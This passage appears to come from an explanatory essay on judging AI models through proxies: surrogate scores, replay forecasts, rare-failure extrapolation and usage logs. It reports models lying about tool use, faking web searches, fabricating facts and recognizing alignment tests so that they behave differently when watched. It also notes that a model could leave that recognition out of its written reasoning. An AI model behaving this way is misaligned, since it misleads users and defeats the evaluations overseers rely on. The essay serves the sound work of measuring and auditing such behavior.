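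In 1989, Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a good surrogate. If *T* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, the condition is

*Y* ⊥ *T* | *S*.

Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help us predict the outcome. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and others later developed methods to test across many trials whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome, which is called *trial-level surrogacy*. A surrogate can predict which patients will live longer without predicting which drugs will lengthen lives. For example, a drug that shrinks tumors might not lengthen lives if it also damages the heart.

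Schultzberg treats each change to an AI product as a trial and proves that either condition can hold without the other. In one construction, four kinds of change are equally common.

| Change | Effect on the score | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −1 |

Each change affects the outcome only through the score, so Prentice's condition holds every time. But a higher score is good for users under A and C and bad for them under B and D. A developer cannot tell from a rise of one or two points whether the change will help.

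In the opposite construction, every change moves the score and the outcome by the same amount, but an individual user's score is a noisy measurement. Even given that score, knowing which version the user had helps predict the outcome, so Prentice's condition fails. The average score would still be a perfect guide to which changes to make.

Checking a judge against human labels on single outputs therefore can't establish trial-level surrogacy. The developer needs a record of past changes, with the effect of each on both the proxy and the outcome. One past change isn't enough, because its effects on the two could agree by coincidence.

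### How noise hides a real relationship

Random error in the estimates of both effects will make the relationship look weaker than it is, even with a good record. Schultzberg's example is an AI customer support agent, where the proxy is an automated evaluation of its replies and the outcome is whether customers' problems get solved.

The true effects of different changes on the evaluation score have a variance of 4, in squared percentage points, and random error adds 1. The *reliability* of the estimates, which is the share of their variance that is real, is therefore 4/5 = 0.8. For the outcome, the true variance is 0.09 and the error adds another 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true squared correlation between the effects is 0.6, the developer will observe

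0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A squared correlation is the square of the covariance divided by the product of the two variances. Independent errors increase both variances without changing the covariance, so they lower the squared correlation. This effect is called *attenuation*. Here the squared covariance is 0.216, so the true squared correlation is 0.216/(4 × 0.09) = 0.6 and the observed one is 0.216/(5 × 0.18) = 0.24. A developer who didn't know about attenuation might abandon a useful evaluation.

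The developer can correct the estimates by subtracting the error variances, which can be estimated from the size of each test. In simulations with 200 past changes and reliabilities of 0.5, the true squared correlation was 0.5. Uncorrected estimates of it averaged about 0.13 and corrected estimates about 0.53, though individual corrected estimates were typically off by 0.17.

The correction assumes that the two estimates have independent errors. If a company scores the same user sessions that its A/B test measures, chance variation in the sample can raise both estimates. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, a true value of 0.6 appeared as 0.86. Labeling the same replies twice helps when comparing a judge with experts, but here overlapping data make the proxy look more predictive than it is.

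Mixing different kinds of change can also create a false relationship. Suppose that small prompt edits lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, while new models raise both by 3 points. If the effects on score and outcome are uncorrelated within each group and each has a variance of 1, their squared correlation is still 0.81 when the groups are combined. That figure reflects only that new models beat prompt edits on both measures, so it doesn't help in choosing between two prompts. Schultzberg considers the usual practice of validating benchmarks across very different models an extreme case of this mistake.

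### When to skip the live experiment

Schultzberg turns the relationship into a decision rule. The company makes a change without an A/B test if the score rises enough, drops the change if the score falls enough, and runs the test otherwise. The thresholds limit the risk of error, for example by allowing at most a 10% chance that an approved change brings no benefit or does harm.

For the support agent, the rule approves gains of at least 2.94 points and rejects losses of at least 3.02. It settles only about 20% of cases (14% approved and 6% rejected), even though the squared correlation is fairly strong at 0.6. With a squared correlation of 0.3, it would settle about 3%.

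Schultzberg tried the rule on 183 experiments from Upworthy, a website that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article. The proxy was GPT-4o-mini's rating, from 0 to 100, of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The outcome was how many people clicked. The reliabilities were high (0.93 and 0.74), but the corrected squared correlation was only 0.023. The rule approved a new headline only if its rating was at least 134 points higher, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 cases were sent to a live experiment.

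These tests were of headlines, not safety. The proxy was also a poor match for the outcome, since a headline can attract clicks by withholding the point of the article. The result illustrates how the rule prevents decisions based on a precise but irrelevant score, but it is weak evidence of how often AI evaluations are irrelevant. Persson and colleagues had more success with the same archive by using a model's predictions in place of human outcomes. The raw predictions recovered 39% of the effect seen in people, and calibrating them with human data recovered the rest.

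The rule would need stricter limits for safety decisions because it controls how often a change has the wrong effect, not how bad that effect is. A 10% risk of making customer support slightly worse may be acceptable, but that level of risk is unacceptable when the result could be the release of a much more dangerous model.

### Errors that nobody measures

Adopting the rule also removes evidence about whether it works, because the company now measures real outcomes only for changes with middling scores and approves or rejects the others without an experiment. Engineers might find ways to raise the score without helping users. Schultzberg proves that if this affected only the approved changes, no analysis of the remaining experiments could detect it.

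Partway through a simulation, very large gains in the evaluation stopped translating into better outcomes. The company continued to approve about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, but 31% of the approved changes had no benefit or did harm, above the promised maximum of 10%. Some affected changes still went to A/B tests because their scores were noisy, but monitoring those tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

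Schultzberg proposes running experiments to audit a random fraction of the changes that the rule approves. In the simulation, auditing 40% of them detected the problem in 96% of runs, usually within about four rounds of decisions. The average number of bad changes approved after the problem began fell from 59 to 23. The audits needn't delay the changes, since the company can make each change for most users while a small group keeps the old version.

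As with audits of a judge, the sample has to be random. Old records can also be unrepresentative if the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had passed an informal check. Schultzberg shows that correcting such records for noise can subtract more variation than they contain, making a true squared correlation of 0.6 look like 1.

Errors could go unnoticed in the same way under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because models with low scores can skip the deep dive. A company releases too few major models to learn much from a random fraction of them, so it may have to examine nearly all of them, or choose capabilities at random to examine in each model. Periodic trials with people could also serve as audits if they included models with reassuring scores.

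### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on whether tests before release predict behavior afterwards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the replay method, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in old ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader counts misbehavior in the rewritten replies and, after release, in real conversations. The method is a successor to the "production evaluations" that OpenAI described in December 2025, and OpenAI also used it for GPT-5.6.

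The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. Eight of the results follow, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
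| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The method correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst miss was *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

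Forecasting that no category's rate will change takes much less work than replaying conversations. Replaying beat this forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that replaying won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most wants to know about. But nobody can identify these categories before release, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the "no change" forecast will be off by at least that factor.

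#### Predicting the direction of change

The same data allow a small safety version of the test that Schultzberg recommends. They cover three new releases and nine kinds of forbidden content, which gives 27 changes in real use to predict. Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 20 cases, and OpenAI's older test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models, did so in 16. Of the 13 changes of at least a factor of 1.5, replaying conversations got 12 right and the older test got 7.

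The older test was right on seven of the 13 large changes, somewhat better than a coin flip. Three of its six misses were for extremism, where it found no unsafe replies from any of the models and so predicted no change. It got seven of the other ten right. The rate of extremist content in real use rose about fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a set of prompts that produces no failures can't detect such an increase. Three releases are too few to establish how well either test will do on the next one.

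#### What the forecasts compare

The same AI grader produced both the forecasts and the observed rates. If it missed half of all harassment in both, the forecast could match the observed rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high. Agreement therefore shows that OpenAI can predict the rates its grader will produce. To measure the true rate of misbehavior, people would need to label a random sample of the real conversations.

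To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference from the real rates then had to come from the simulation, not from changes in what users asked. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the biggest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause, a difference between the software that replayed conversations and the software that runs ChatGPT. But the test covered a period when people used similar chatbots in similar ways, so it offers little reassurance about a model that can do something quite new.

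Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. The researchers' forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less. This accuracy could help an auditor find large problems but not settle a close comparison.

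### Behaviors too rare to appear in tests

In OpenAI's experiments, replaying conversations couldn't measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handles a billion messages a day could still produce 5,000 such failures daily.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly Anthropic researchers, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They estimated each request's probability of producing a harmful reply, even when the model usually refused. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest tends to grow predictably as the number of requests increases.

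Only one request in *n* has a probability of a harmful reply above *Q*(*n*). They assume that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* is multiplied by ten. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Then −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If this continues, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce a harmful reply almost 2% of the time.

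Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten riskiest requests in each test. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the result. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

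A forecast that is within a factor of ten can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but it can't show whether a model meets a precise limit. Some of the remaining forecasts had enormous errors. The "observed" figures also came from a simulated release that drew new requests from the same source as the test requests, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The models date from 2024, and most of the measurements tracked the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is itself a proxy for harmful help.

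### Models that recognize tests

A proxy can also fail because the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real tasks, recognizes 80% of tests and never misbehaves in the tests it recognizes. It will misbehave in 0.8% of tests. If its successor misbehaves in 8% of real tasks but recognizes 95% of tests, the rate measured in tests will fall to 0.4% even though the real rate has doubled.

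Checking the judge against experts wouldn't reveal this problem, because the replies in the test really are harmless. The error comes from the situation in which the developer collected them.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They showed each full conversation to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether the conversation was a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how its behavior would be overseen or scored.

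| Source of the conversations | Called a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

(Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly pursues its own goals, and tests for reward hacking check whether it exploits flaws in how a task is scored.)

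The first column shows that the model can recognize nearly every traditional test when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question. But it may not think about being tested unless asked, and even if it does, it may not act differently. A model has no obvious reason to solve a mathematics problem differently on a test. The tests for scheming are more worrying, because they are meant to measure good behavior and the model mentioned being tested in over a quarter of cases.

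Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues found that thoughts about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem for ordinary chat, at least with GPT-5.2. The problem is harder to avoid when a model works as an agent, because the test has to imitate files, websites and other software. When another AI model simulated these tools by simply making up their responses, a GPT-5.4-based detector mistook the simulation for real use only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.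 A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

The last two columns also depend on the model putting its reasoning in writing. A later model could mention tests less often because it recognizes them less often or because it leaves that recognition out of its written reasoning. Comparing its behavior in tests and in real use is therefore a better check than reading its reasoning alone.

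### What usage logs can and can't show

Logs of real use avoid the artificiality of tests, but the rate of misbehavior in them depends on more than the model. It also depends on what people ask and on which failures somebody notices:

recorded rate = sum over types of use of (share of use × true failure rate × share of failures detected).

Suppose a model fails 10 times per 100,000 ordinary requests and 500 times per 100,000 requests about computer security. If 10% of requests are about security, the overall rate is 59 per 100,000. A new model has the same two failure rates but attracts more programmers, which raises the share of security requests to 20% and the overall rate to 108 per 100,000. Someone comparing only the overall rates would conclude that the new model was nearly twice as bad.

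Now suppose users reported half of the old model's failures but report only a quarter of the new model's, because the new failures are more convincing. The recorded rates would be about 30 and 27, so the recorded rate would fall slightly even though the new model fails more often.

Replaying the same conversations with both models removes the difference in requests. Adjusting for the type of request can also help, but only if unconfoundedness holds. This assumption fails if people with riskier aims choose a particular model and the logs don't record those aims. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, misbehavior rates varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Changes in users' requests may explain some of this variation, but OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during these periods.

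*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) describes the same problem for features of a chatbot's replies. Students asking about homework may get replies with more facts and also use the chatbot more. Facts would then be correlated with heavy use in the logs, even if adding facts to replies about relationships would make people use the chatbot less.

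They propose using the chatbot's randomness. The same question can produce a factual reply one time and a less factual one the next, so chance partly decides what each user sees. If the company records a second reply that the user could have received, and how likely it was compared with the first, analysts can estimate the effect of more factual replies without knowing everything about the user. This estimate includes the effect of anything that usually accompanies facts in the replies, such as greater length. The extra replies cost money, but the company can generate them later for only a sample of conversations.

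This method doesn't help with failures that nobody detects. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find new kinds of misbehavior by analyzing how users respond. This can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but a user who believes a false answer has no reason to object to it. OpenAI's replay study also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data for training. People planning to misuse a model may be especially likely to use temporary chats.
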